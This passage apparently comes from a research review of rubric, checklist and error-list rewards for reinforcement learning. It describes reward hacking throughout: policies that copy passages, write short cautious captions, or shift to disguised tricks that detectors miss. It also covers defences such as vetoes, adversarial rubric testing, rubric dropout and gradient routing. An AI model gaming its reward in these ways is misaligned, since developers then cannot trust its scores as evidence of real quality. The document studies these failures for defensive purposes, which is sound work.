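| Rubric by GPT-4o, one score | 0.319 | 0.366 |

The single score won all four comparisons. Adding up the criteria beat having no rubric on HealthBench, but not on GPQA. The GPQA results are averages of four evaluation runs, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05, so some of those gaps may be due to chance. The two methods are closer in the paper's revised figures, as transcribed in Papernotes' *rubrics as rewards reinforcement learning beyond verifiable domains*, at 29.7% and 31.2% on HealthBench and 36.9% and 37.6% on GPQA. In that version, both beat the score without a rubric on both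 tests.

Some of the benefit came from the reference answers, since a judge that compared each reply with the reference did about as well as one with a rubric. But rubrics written without reference answers also helped. In further runs on HealthBench's own prompts, policies trained with them scored 31% to 34%, compared with 24% when training used a single score and no rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge can balance the criteria to suit each prompt, which fixed weights cannot do. Summing the scores also lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation.

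*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so scoring by the judge's probability that each criterion holds gives nearly the same result as counting yes-or-no verdicts.

### Checklists for following instructions

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that scoring responses against a checklist worked better than using a single score from the same judge. They generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions and sampled two responses to each instruction from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain letter three times, they also used a program to check the response. They then took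 a weighted average to get the final score.

The researchers then trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The first three benchmarks below test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two test general helpfulness.

| Source of preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
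|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved on the original model in every column. The Skywork reward model did better than the checklist on general helpfulness, so the title somewhat overstates the results.

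This set-up limited noise in the judge's scores in ways that EEC did not. The researchers averaged 25 scores for every item and discarded the 60% of pairs whose responses differed least. The gains on FollowBench became less consistent with fewer scores per item. DPO also used responses sampled before training began, so the policy could not discover a new exploit and repeat it for more reward, as it can under GRPO.

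Even so, some policies in early experiments wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information.

To produce their best checklists, a model first read several responses of varying quality and listed all the ways they might fail. Policies trained with these checklists scored 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 72.8 for policies trained with checklists drawn from the instruction alone. Unlike the try-on judge's lists, these were complete before scoring began, and both responses in a pair were scored on the same items.

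### Errors marked in translations

Translation researchers have long had professionals mark each error in a text, along with its type and severity, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Models such as xCOMET are trained to predict these marks. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used xCOMET's marks as a reward in two ways. One policy received a single reward per sentence, averaged from the severities of its errors. The other received a separate reward for each word, based on whether the word was part of an error and how severe that error was.

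Both rewards used the same error marks, so comparing them isolates the value of locating errors. In English-to-German translation, Tower, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 72.2 on the automatic metric COMET-22 before reinforcement learning, 72.4 after training with sentence rewards, and 74.7 after training with word rewards. COMET-22 is closely related to xCOMET and may share its biases, but the score on a separate metric, BLEURT, also rose, from 70.6 to 71.8.

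Human evaluation gave a less clear result. On 200 fairly short texts, two professional translators gave average scores of 61.5 for word-level rewards and 62.2 for sentence-level rewards. On a second set of longer texts, word-level rewards scored 2.3 points higher. In both tests, however, the sentence-level policy was trained on xCOMET's ordinary quality score instead of the averaged errors, so the two rewards differed in more than whether they located the errors.

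Ramos and colleagues also report that word rewards made training more stable, citing a steadier rise in the average reward. They caution that the two rewards have different scales, so the curves are not directly comparable. The better scores are therefore stronger evidence for word rewards than the smoother curves are.

The numbers assigned to each severity mattered a great deal. The next table shows five sets of word rewards for English to French, with everything else unchanged. The model scored 86.0 before reinforcement learning.

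| Correct word | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | COMET-22 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.2 |

The standard MQM scale, in the second row, brought no improvement. The same error marks helped, made no difference or did harm depending on the numbers assigned to them. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to abrupt jumps between severities, which they think destabilise learning. That doesn't explain why the gradual penalties in the third row failed.

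*Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) fine-tunes translation models without a judge, using errors that people have marked. Training lowers the probability of the words in an error and ignores the correct words that follow it. The policy therefore has no judge to exploit, but the method needs human annotations.

Tencent's recent translation models come closer to EEC. In the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the reward combined a judge's scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit, much as implicit error counting (IEC) combines five aspect scores. For *Hy-MT2* (2026), the company switched to a judge that lists errors. Each translation starts with 100 points and loses 10 to 20 for a major error and 2 to 5 for a minor one. A fatal error, such as using the wrong language, reduces the score to zero.

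A translation with one 15-point error and two 3-point errors would score 79 points, or 0.79. The reward also penalises length, so the translation would lose another 0.10 if it were 20% longer than the reference. A program gives zero to translations with severe repetition or mixed languages before they reach the judge.

The new 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.2 on a 2025 translation test graded by a language model, up from 75.9 for its predecessor. EEC-style rewards can therefore be part of a successful training process. But Tencent also changed several other stages of training and reports no comparison with a single-score reward, so the gain may have come from the other changes.

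Reward hacking also occurs in translation. *GRRM* (2026) describes severe failures with a judge that scored each translation separately, especially for translation out of English.

### A successful list of errors in captions

The successful method closest to EEC is *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write detailed image captions. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the model's caption with a reference caption and lists the differences. It checks each difference against the image, because the reference may be wrong too, and records any errors with their severity. A formula then calculates the reward.

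The researchers used GRPO to train some policies on this reward and others on single scores from the same judge, keeping the images, starting model and training settings the same.

| Training reward | Average score on a public captioning test | Score for counting objects |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single score, no reference caption | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Single score, with reference caption | 67.9 | 37.0 |
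| Error list, policy's errors only | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Error list, policy's errors compared with the reference's | 71.5 | 49.8 |

Here the single score was easier to exploit. Policies trained on it quickly earned high rewards with short, cautious captions, which contained fewer false claims but left out more of the picture. The error list counts omissions as well as false claims, so writing shorter captions is not an easy way to raise the reward.

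*ClaimDiff-RL* also avoids one of EEC's problems, which is that an empty list earns a perfect reward. When the judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward.

One of its formulas still lets a policy raise its reward by adding trivial details. The formula counts only the policy's errors, divides their total weight by the number of differences times the maximum weight, and subtracts the result from 1. If two of four differences are errors of the highest severity, the reward is 0.5. If the policy adds four correct but trivial details that the reference lacks, and the judge lists them as differences, the reward rises to 0.75, though both errors remain. The researchers don't report a policy exploiting this.

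### One suspected error and an outside check

A judge can flag a single error instead of listing them all. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, the critic, which flags one claim as wrong in a biography written by the policy. An outside program, FactScore, then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train on these rewards, so the critic adapts as the policy improves.

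The table compares this with FactTune-FS, an earlier method that checks every factual claim, and with a learned reward model, on eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
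| Check one suspected error at a time | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

Naming one suspect at a time cut the number of checks by 83% and slightly raised accuracy. But checking every claim also worked well, even though each biography produced a different list. So training can succeed with long, variable lists, at least when an outside source can settle each item.

Wu and colleagues tested the outside check by replacing its verdicts with random ones. After this training, 60.7% of the smaller Qwen3-4B's facts were correct, down from 61.9% before. They conclude that unreliable checks destabilise training, but a change this small could also mean that the model learned nothing.

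When the critic was no longer updated, the share of correct facts reached 82.5%, just above the 81.7% with an updated critic. This was partly because the policy wrote less, producing 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. Like most lists of errors, this one doesn't penalise omissions.

The method also worked for code, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 55.9. Wu and colleagues report 97.5% fewer test runs, but part of that reduction comes from using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. The reduction per problem was about 73%.

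### How the cases differ

The cases differ in four ways that might explain why itemised scoring succeeded or failed.

| Method | Source of the items | Independent check | How items become a reward | Reward for each location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEC for try-on | New list for each picture | No | Formula | No |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Rubric for each prompt | No | Formula or judge | No |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Checklist for each prompt | For some items | Formula | No |
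| Ramos and colleagues | New marks for each translation | No | Formula | Yes |
| *Hy-MT2* | New list for each translation | No, apart from length, repetition and mixed languages | Formula | No |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | New list for each caption, guided by a reference | No, the same judge checks the image | Formula | No |
| Wu and colleagues | One suspected error per check | Yes | Result of the check | No |

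In experiments that used the same rubrics and changed only how the items were combined, a single score from the judge usually worked better than a sum. This fits the success of IEC, but formulas can work too, and most of the successful methods in the table use one. The severity tests in translation suggest that poorly chosen numbers can be enough to make a formula fail.

There is also direct evidence that locating errors helps, but only in translation and only from automatic metrics. This approach would be harder to apply to an omission, such as a missing sleeve, because an omission has no words or pixels of its own to penalise.

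The value of an independent check is more of a conjecture. The test with random verdicts shows that a check has to be informative. Wu and colleagues did not train a policy on the critic's own unchecked opinions, which they would have had to do to show that the check also has to be independent.

No training experiment has compared a fixed list with a new one for each output while keeping the judge and formula the same. Sabour and colleagues got better clocks by splitting their question into fixed parts, but they changed its wording at the same time. In the try-on experiment, the fixed rubric did better than EEC on flat garments, but it also used a different formula.

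The best indirect evidence comes from *ClaimDiff-RL*. When its judge re-examined the same captions without a reference, it found 36% fewer false claims and 45% fewer omissions. A judge without a reference apparently overlooks many errors, especially missing details. The try-on judge made the same kind of mistake when it listed no defects in a dress without sleeves.

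## Does adding known tricks to the list stop them?

Penalising a known trick can make it rarer, but training then reinforces whatever else scores well, which may be a worse trick. Two approaches have given better results, though neither closes every loophole. One is to cancel the reward that a trick earns without rewarding its absence, and the other is to look for loopholes before training starts.

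### Detectors for two faults in pictures

Arena Intelligence runs a public leaderboard on which people compare pictures from unnamed generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes how the company's researchers trained FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters. The first version of the reward combined a preference model, trained on about 5 million human votes, with two checklists, one for what the prompt asked for and one for unwanted additions.

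The researchers then examined 205 failures of the trained generator. Two exploits kept recurring, the garbled text and the unwanted photorealism described earlier.

They wrote a detector for each fault, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. Garbled text is visible in a single picture, but it is hard to tell from one picture whether the generator has become too photorealistic, so for that fault the judge compared the new picture with one the untrained generator had made from the same prompt. A language model also decided in advance which detectors applied to each prompt, since photorealism isn't a fault in a picture meant to look like a photograph.

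The detectors acted as a veto. A flagged picture lost any positive score from the preference model but kept a negative one. Unflagged pictures received no bonus.

An invented example shows how this differs from an ordinary penalty. A prompt asks for a cartoon, and the generator produces three pictures that differ only in their preference scores:

| Picture | No detector | Subtract 1 if flagged | Subtract 3 if flagged | Veto |
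|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Photorealistic | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Good cartoon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor cartoon | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The small penalty leaves the photorealistic picture level with the good cartoon. The large one puts it below the poor cartoon, so a cartoon of any quality scores higher. The veto puts the good cartoon first without overrating the poor one. However, the vetoed picture is still slightly above the group's mean of −0.1, so training on this group would make photorealism a little more likely.

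The next table shows how often each trained generator's pictures beat the untrained generator's on 1,000 prompts, according to two outside judges.

| Use of the detectors | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Added to the reward as a separate score | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| Veto on every prompt | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| Veto only where the fault applies | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the first and fourth models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

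Adding the detectors to the reward made the pictures worse than leaving them out. When PickScore, a public preference model, was used in place of the company's own, adding the detectors cut the win rate against the untrained model from 58.1% to 41.9%, as judged by Gemini, so the pictures were worse than before any training. The researchers think a separate score gives the generator something new to exploit, because it can earn reward just by satisfying the detectors.

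The veto avoided this damage but didn't raise the overall win rate either. It seems to have changed the generator in the intended way, since clean text accounted for 9% of the vetoed model's wins and only 3% of the other model's. But it also brought new failures. The model without detectors clearly lost to the untrained generator on 204 prompts, and the vetoed model did on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups, so the veto removed 112 clear losses and added 142.

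The two models failed on different prompts, so the researchers averaged their parameters, and the averaged model had the best result in the table. Averaging two checkpoints from the vetoed run alone gave 64.4%, so part of the gain may come from averaging itself.

People's votes on the leaderboard show a similar pattern. The untrained generator was rated 1,133, the model without detectors 1,190 and the averaged model 1,202 (margin of error 13). Most of the improvement came before the detectors were added, and the final 12 points could be chance. The researchers trained with only one random seed, and they chose each run's best checkpoint using the same prompts and the same Gemini judge that produced the reported win rates.

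### How a penalty can lead to a worse exploit

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, reports a penalty that made matters much worse. Nagori trained policies to answer questions using retrieved documents. Judges of such systems often have no reference answer, so they check whether the reply is faithful to the documents. The policies were trained on word-based measures of the qualities these judges look for, which take little compute. A policy can score well on overlap with the documents by copying from them, even if the copied passage doesn't answer the question.

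Nagori tested two fixes, a format penalty and a step called cleaning, in a two-by-two experiment with six random seeds. The rate of verbatim copying was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the format penalty.

Copying made the answers worse. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, policies trained with the standard set-up gave the right answer in their own words 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the untrained model. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A reference-free judge would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful. Other exploits were less harmful. Policies that repeated the question inside tags lost no accuracy, and those that stated an answer before copying kept the answer but surrounded it with unnecessary text.

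These differences in harm matter because a penalty changes which exploit scores best. Here are three invented behaviours, with a penalty of 0.4 on decorative formatting:

| Behaviour | Reward | Reward with penalty | Real quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Answer with decorative formatting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Copied passage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Before the penalty, training favours the decorated answer, which is slightly worse than a plain one. Afterwards it favours the copied passage, and quality falls from 0.6 to 0.2, even though the penalty has eliminated the formatting. A penalty helps only if a good answer scores higher than every exploit the policy can still find. A developer who can forecast the next exploit, as Lyu and colleagues tried to do, is more likely to choose a penalty that helps.

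Nagori's penalty also had a maximum, so it stopped growing once an output was bad enough. If every output in a group receives the maximum penalty, the penalty cancels out of GRPO's advantages and the remaining differences in reward decide the update. That might have contributed to the copying, though the change in ranking shown in the table could be enough to explain it.

Imperfect detection causes a related problem, because the policy can move to a disguised version of the same trick. The average reward for a trick is then

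reward before the penalty − detection rate × penalty

Suppose a trick scores 1.0, honest work scores 0.6, and a flagged output loses 0.8. If the detector catches the obvious version of the trick 90% of the time and a disguised version 10% of the time, the obvious version averages 0.28, which is worse than honest work, but the disguised version averages 0.92, which is still better.

A penalty of 5 would cut the disguised trick's reward to 0.5, just below the reward for honest work. But if the detector also wrongly flags 10% of honest outputs, the reward for honest work drops to 0.1 and the disguised trick earns more again. A larger penalty helps only if the detector flags the trick more often than it flags honest work.

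As a list of penalties grows, new ones may also overlap with old ones and punish the same behaviour several times. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model therefore compares each proposed penalty with the existing ones and rejects any that overlap. It is told to reject a proposal when in doubt. This keeps the list short, but a new variant of an old trick may go unpenalised if the existing wording doesn't quite fit it.

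### Attacking a rubric before training on it

A developer can also look for loopholes before the policy finds them. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write medical tasks, each with its own rubric, and tested every rubric before using it in training.

An adversary (another language model) reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The rubric is sent for repair unless the judge scores the honest answer at least 0.20 higher. Nearly 99% of the generated rubrics failed this test. This overstates the problem, because it includes rubrics under which the honest answer scored higher, but by less than 0.20.

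To repair a rubric, a model proposes new requirements and prohibitions and keeps only those that the honest answer satisfies and the exploit violates. The model then rewrites the task and rubric, and the adversary attacks again. The new version replaces the old one only if the exploit does less well against the honest answer than before. After at most two rounds, the task goes into training, even if the adversary still wins.

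About four fifths of the accepted criteria were requirements, and most of these demanded a specific correct statement. This is because a typical exploit names every expected topic but leaves out the facts. For example, if a criterion asks an answer to mention the maximum dose of paracetamol, "Never exceed the maximum dose" meets it without telling the patient what the dose is. A ban on vague remarks about dosage might catch that sentence, but the policy could find another wording that the judge accepts. A requirement to state that adults should take no more than 4 grams in 24 hours excludes every answer without the figure, however it is worded.

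Requirements do little about false statements, though. Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 exploits and found that a third contained wrong content that no criterion penalised, and another third depended on a loose reading of a criterion. Adding mostly requirements could also encourage the long, error-prone answers that rubric training produced in earlier experiments. Dai and colleagues counter this by subtracting 0.0147 from the reward for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a reply of 6,000 characters loses about 0.12.

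When the researchers attacked 293 repaired rubrics again, they found a new exploit in 247 (84%). This attack is a harsher test than training, because the adversary deliberately writes a useless answer, while a policy can learn an exploit only after producing it among its sampled answers. The result is still strong evidence that many exploits remain after one or two rounds of repair.

The policies nevertheless improved on criteria that were not used in training. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians, and its scoring deducts points for length. A 27-billion-parameter policy scored 37.4 out of 100 before training, 39.2 after training on generated tasks with ordinary rubrics, and 51.6 after training with the full method. A 9-billion-parameter policy scored 10.9 points higher with the full method than with ordinary rubrics.

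Most of that gain remained without the attacks. The full method also revises the instructions used to write tasks and rubrics during training, based on how the policy is doing. When the researchers kept these revisions but removed the adversary, the smaller policy scored only 2.7 points lower than with the full method.

The larger policy also did better outside medicine, although its training tasks were all medical. On PRBench Hard, which has 550 finance and legal tasks, it gained 6.6 points over the untrained model, compared with 1.2 for ordinary rubrics. On ProfBench, which has only 40 tasks, it gained 8.0 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary rubrics. These scores are better evidence of quality than the training reward, but all of these benchmarks also use rubrics. Scores from a judge without a rubric might improve less, as happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies.

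*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop of up to seven rounds but defines a successful attack more strictly. The response must get full marks, and a separate judge must confirm that it has a serious defect. In one example, the rubric checked only whether a response named Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

RubricArmor's test for a repair is weaker than that of Dai and colleagues, whose comparison with an honest answer guards against a bad response outscoring a sound one. RubricArmor requires only that the revised rubric give the bad response less than full marks and that a reviewing model approve the changes. With 20 equally weighted criteria, a bad response that fails one still scores 0.95, more than a sound answer that misses two minor points.

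The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to score pairs of responses from nine test sets in which one response was known to be better. Repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was lower when either part of the attack was removed. It was 71.7% when the model looked for loopholes without writing out responses, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric.

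Accuracy on a fixed set of responses has poorly predicted how well a judge works in training, so training results matter more. In training, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings, with three different policies.

### Hiding some criteria at each step

Another option is to keep the criteria but vary which ones count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. Replies to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock opening that makes any reply look "well organised" therefore earns credit only at some steps.

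Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout changes each reply's average advantage only by a common scale factor, so a trick that raises the reward under the full rubric still raises it on average under dropout. Dropout also adds noise, and adds the most to replies whose lead depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might work, not as an established mechanism.

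The table gives the reference judge's scores on medical and research questions. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and questions | Full rubric, peak | Full rubric, late | Half hidden, peak | Half hidden, late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, research | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, research | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
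| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, research | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Hiding half the criteria raised the late score in five of the six cases and made no difference in the sixth. It also reduced false credit. For the 8B policy on research questions, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%.

But dropout only reduced the decline. On research questions, the 8B policy still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Its late score of 57.4 was also 10 points below the peak the full rubric reached at about step 200. A developer who can run a reference judge occasionally would therefore gain more from stopping near the peak than from dropout. The reference judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional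 checks but not for scoring every reply. Dropout needs no extra calls to either judge, so it makes sense as a safeguard against stopping too late.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all ask for a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear at only 12.5% of steps. At the other steps, at least one of them still rewards the same stock opening. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so all three disappear at 50% of steps. Yang and colleagues report that this improved the reference judge's scores further at the same dropout rate. Neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

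### Removing what the policy learned from flagged outputs

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, keep the detector but don't rely on a penalty to suppress what it flags. Their method, GRAFT, attaches extra parameters to the policy. When the detector flags an output, the update from that output can change only a designated set of these parameters. The developer deletes that set after training, which removes the exploit if the method works.

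A small example shows what is wrong with the usual alternatives. Suppose a group has four outputs. Two use the same trick and would each get a reward of 1, but the detector flags only one of them. The other two are honest attempts with a reward of 0.5. The table gives the advantages:

| Treatment of the flagged output | Flagged trick | Missed trick | Each honest attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
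| Cut its reward to 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0.00 |
| Discard it | – | +1.41 | −0.71 |

Both remedies push the policy harder towards the missed trick than doing nothing would. The penalty also teaches the policy to distinguish the version the detector catches from the version it misses, since the missed version now earns more. Under GRAFT, a flagged trick keeps its reward, so the policy has no reason to prefer the missed version.

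The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), compares the three approaches. Penalising or discarding flagged outputs nearly eliminated the exploits the detector could recognise but left high rates of those it couldn't. GRAFT led to less hacking than any other method in the comparison, and its policies still did better than the untrained model on the intended task. In one experiment, an exploit based on trivial tests appeared in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted the designated parameters. Afterwards, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero.

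Deleting those parameters also removes exploits that the detector missed, probably because detected and undetected versions of a trick have much in common. Once the designated parameters produce the trick, the rest of the model has little more to learn from undetected examples. In some cases the designated parameters had also learned other kinds of hacking in other environments.

The researchers tested GRAFT only on small models with simple detectors. One set of experiments used six toy environments and a model with 135 million parameters, much smaller than the policies in the rubric experiments. GRAFT also isn't entirely free of penalties, because some runs included separate steps that penalised flagged outputs. It still depends on somebody recognising at least one form of the exploit. If a judge has a bias that nobody has noticed, the detector flags nothing, and whatever the policy learns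 from that bias stays in the parameters that the developer keeps.

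## What does pooled evaluation achieve?

A judge that evaluates a group of outputs together is more consistent and catches defects it would otherwise miss by chance. There is much less evidence that pooled evaluation stops a policy from exploiting the judge's lasting biases. The two main methods are to check every output against one list of the defects found in any of them and to compare the outputs directly.

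### A shared list of defects

The defect score in the try-on experiment comes from a procedure that Ikezogwo and colleagues call *cascaded error counting*. It applies to a group of pictures of the same person and garment, which the judge examines in small blocks:

1. The judge lists the defects in each picture of the first block and marks each one as major or minor.
2. A program standardises the wording ("haloing" becomes "halo") and merges the lists into one vocabulary. If two entries for the same defect differ in severity, it keeps the more serious one.
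3. The judge examines the same pictures again with the vocabulary and its earlier lists in front of it, and adds any defects it missed.
4. The judge checks each later block against the vocabulary and can add a few new entries.
5. Each picture scores 5 for every major defect and 1 for every minor one.

Suppose the garment is a long-sleeved dress and only picture C shows the sleeves:

| Picture | First list | First score | List after re-examination | Final score |
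|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | Visible seam (minor) | 1 | Visible seam, missing sleeves | 6 |
| B | Missing sleeves (major) | 5 | Missing sleeves, flat skirt | 6 |
| C | Flat skirt, dark colour (both minor) | 2 | Flat skirt, dark colour | 2 |

At first, A looks best because the judge noticed the missing sleeves only in B. Pooling adds that defect to the vocabulary, so the judge then looks for it in A. This might correct the rank inversion that explicit error counting (EEC) produced for the tulle dress, which group calibration could not correct. However, Ikezogwo and colleagues don't report a recount for that dress.

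Pooling could greatly reduce missed defects. In the earlier example with four sleeveless pictures, the judge missed the omission a quarter of the time and had a 68% chance of letting at least one picture through. With a shared vocabulary, the omission stays off the list only if the judge misses it in all four pictures, a 0.4% chance. This assumes the misses are independent and that the judge always finds a listed defect when it checks the pictures again. If the judge never notices missing sleeves, pooling doesn't help.

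The basic procedure also never returns to earlier blocks, so it doesn't check them for defects it first notices later. An optional second pass fixes this by checking every picture against the final vocabulary. But it keeps all the defects found in either pass, so it can't remove a false alarm from the first pass.

### Does the shared list match people's choices?

To test the metric, annotators ranked 25 groups of eight pictures from the untrained baseline. Cascaded error counting picked their favourite 60% of the time, compared with 30% for both direct scoring and rubric scoring, and 12.5% expected by chance.

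If 60% means 15 groups out of 25, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%. The interval for 30% runs from about 16% to 50%, so the two overlap. The 30-point gap is a little over two standard errors if we treat the results as independent. This suggests a real difference, but all three methods scored the same groups, so a proper test would need each method's result for each group.

The 30% figure is also odd, because 30% of 25 is 7.5, and the paper doesn't explain it. Rounding to the nearest 10% or counting ties as half would account for it. All the published percentages would also fit a study of only ten groups. In that case, the metric was right six times and the others three times, and the interval for 60% would widen to 31–83%.

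A larger study of this kind still wouldn't show what pooling contributes, because it would have no result for counting defects without a shared list. Cascaded error counting also shows the judge pictures side by side, sometimes more than once, while direct scoring shows it each picture once, alone. Direct scoring might improve with the same advantages.

Ikezogwo and colleagues used the shared list only to measure results. In training, the judge scored each picture separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pooled reward would have prevented EEC's failure or any reward hacking.

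### Scores adjusted side by side

*Stable-Layers* (Rowles, Boss and colleagues at Stability AI, 2026) used pooled evaluation to train a model that splits a picture into separate layers for editing, such as a background and the objects in front of it. The model made 16 attempts per picture. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, first scored each attempt alone on five criteria, each from 0 to 5.

The judge then received all 16 attempts in one numbered grid, together with their first scores, and was instructed to score them again relative to one another and to "spread the scores". These second scores became the reward. This *grid calibration* can change how the attempts rank because the judge looks at them again, whereas group calibration applies a formula to existing scores.

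Rowles and colleagues introduced pooled evaluation because the first scores were often bunched together. Spreading the scores out would achieve almost nothing by itself, since GRPO already divides by their standard deviation. Rescoring can help by correcting the order or by breaking ties, which are likely when 16 attempts receive whole-number scores out of 25.

The researchers trained one model with grid calibration and one without, and tested both on 480 new pictures. The table shows results averaged over four checkpoints between steps 80 and 200.

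| Measure | Before training | Without grid | With grid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Background quality (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Background sharpness (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Structural similarity of background (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Blank or hazy layers per picture (lower is better) | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The grid mostly limited a decline in the background. It helped remove bad layers only at the last checkpoint, where the calibrated model had 0.40 bad layers per picture and the other model had 0.66. This late reversal could be chance, since there was only one run of each kind and there were no human ratings.

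It is also unclear what the judge could learn from the grid. The judge was told to identify which attempts kept whole objects on a single layer, but the grid showed only the recombined pictures. Layers split in very different ways can look identical once recombined. The judge may have relied on the first scores and on small visible differences.

The background measures in the table may be flawed too, making a model that separates less appear to produce better backgrounds. In another comparison, a rival method called LayerD scored highest for background quality, largely because it often returned the original picture almost intact.

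### Win rates as rewards

Another way to pool is to reward each output with its *win rate* against the rest of its group. *Pref-GRPO* contains the most informative experiment on images. Training on scores from a judge called UnifiedReward made a generator's pictures unnaturally dark. The researchers then converted the same scores into win rates by counting how many other pictures in the group each picture outscored. The sample pictures from training on win rates show much less darkening.

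They blame the original problem on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences in score. Converting scores to win rates doesn't remove that effect, because eight pictures with no ties always get win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The top picture's advantage is therefore +1.53 however close the scores were.

Converting scores to win rates limits the influence of an extreme score. Suppose one picture in a group of eight scores 1.0 and the others score between 0.50 and 0.53. The first picture's advantage is +2.64 with the original scores and +1.53 with win rates. If it got its score through a trick, training with win rates reinforces the trick less strongly, but still more than anything else in the group.

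Converting scores to win rates produced a small measured gain. On a benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts, the generator scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training on scores and 64.3 after training on win rates from the same scores. It reached 69.5 with win rates from a different judge that compares pictures directly, so most of the improvement came with the new judge.

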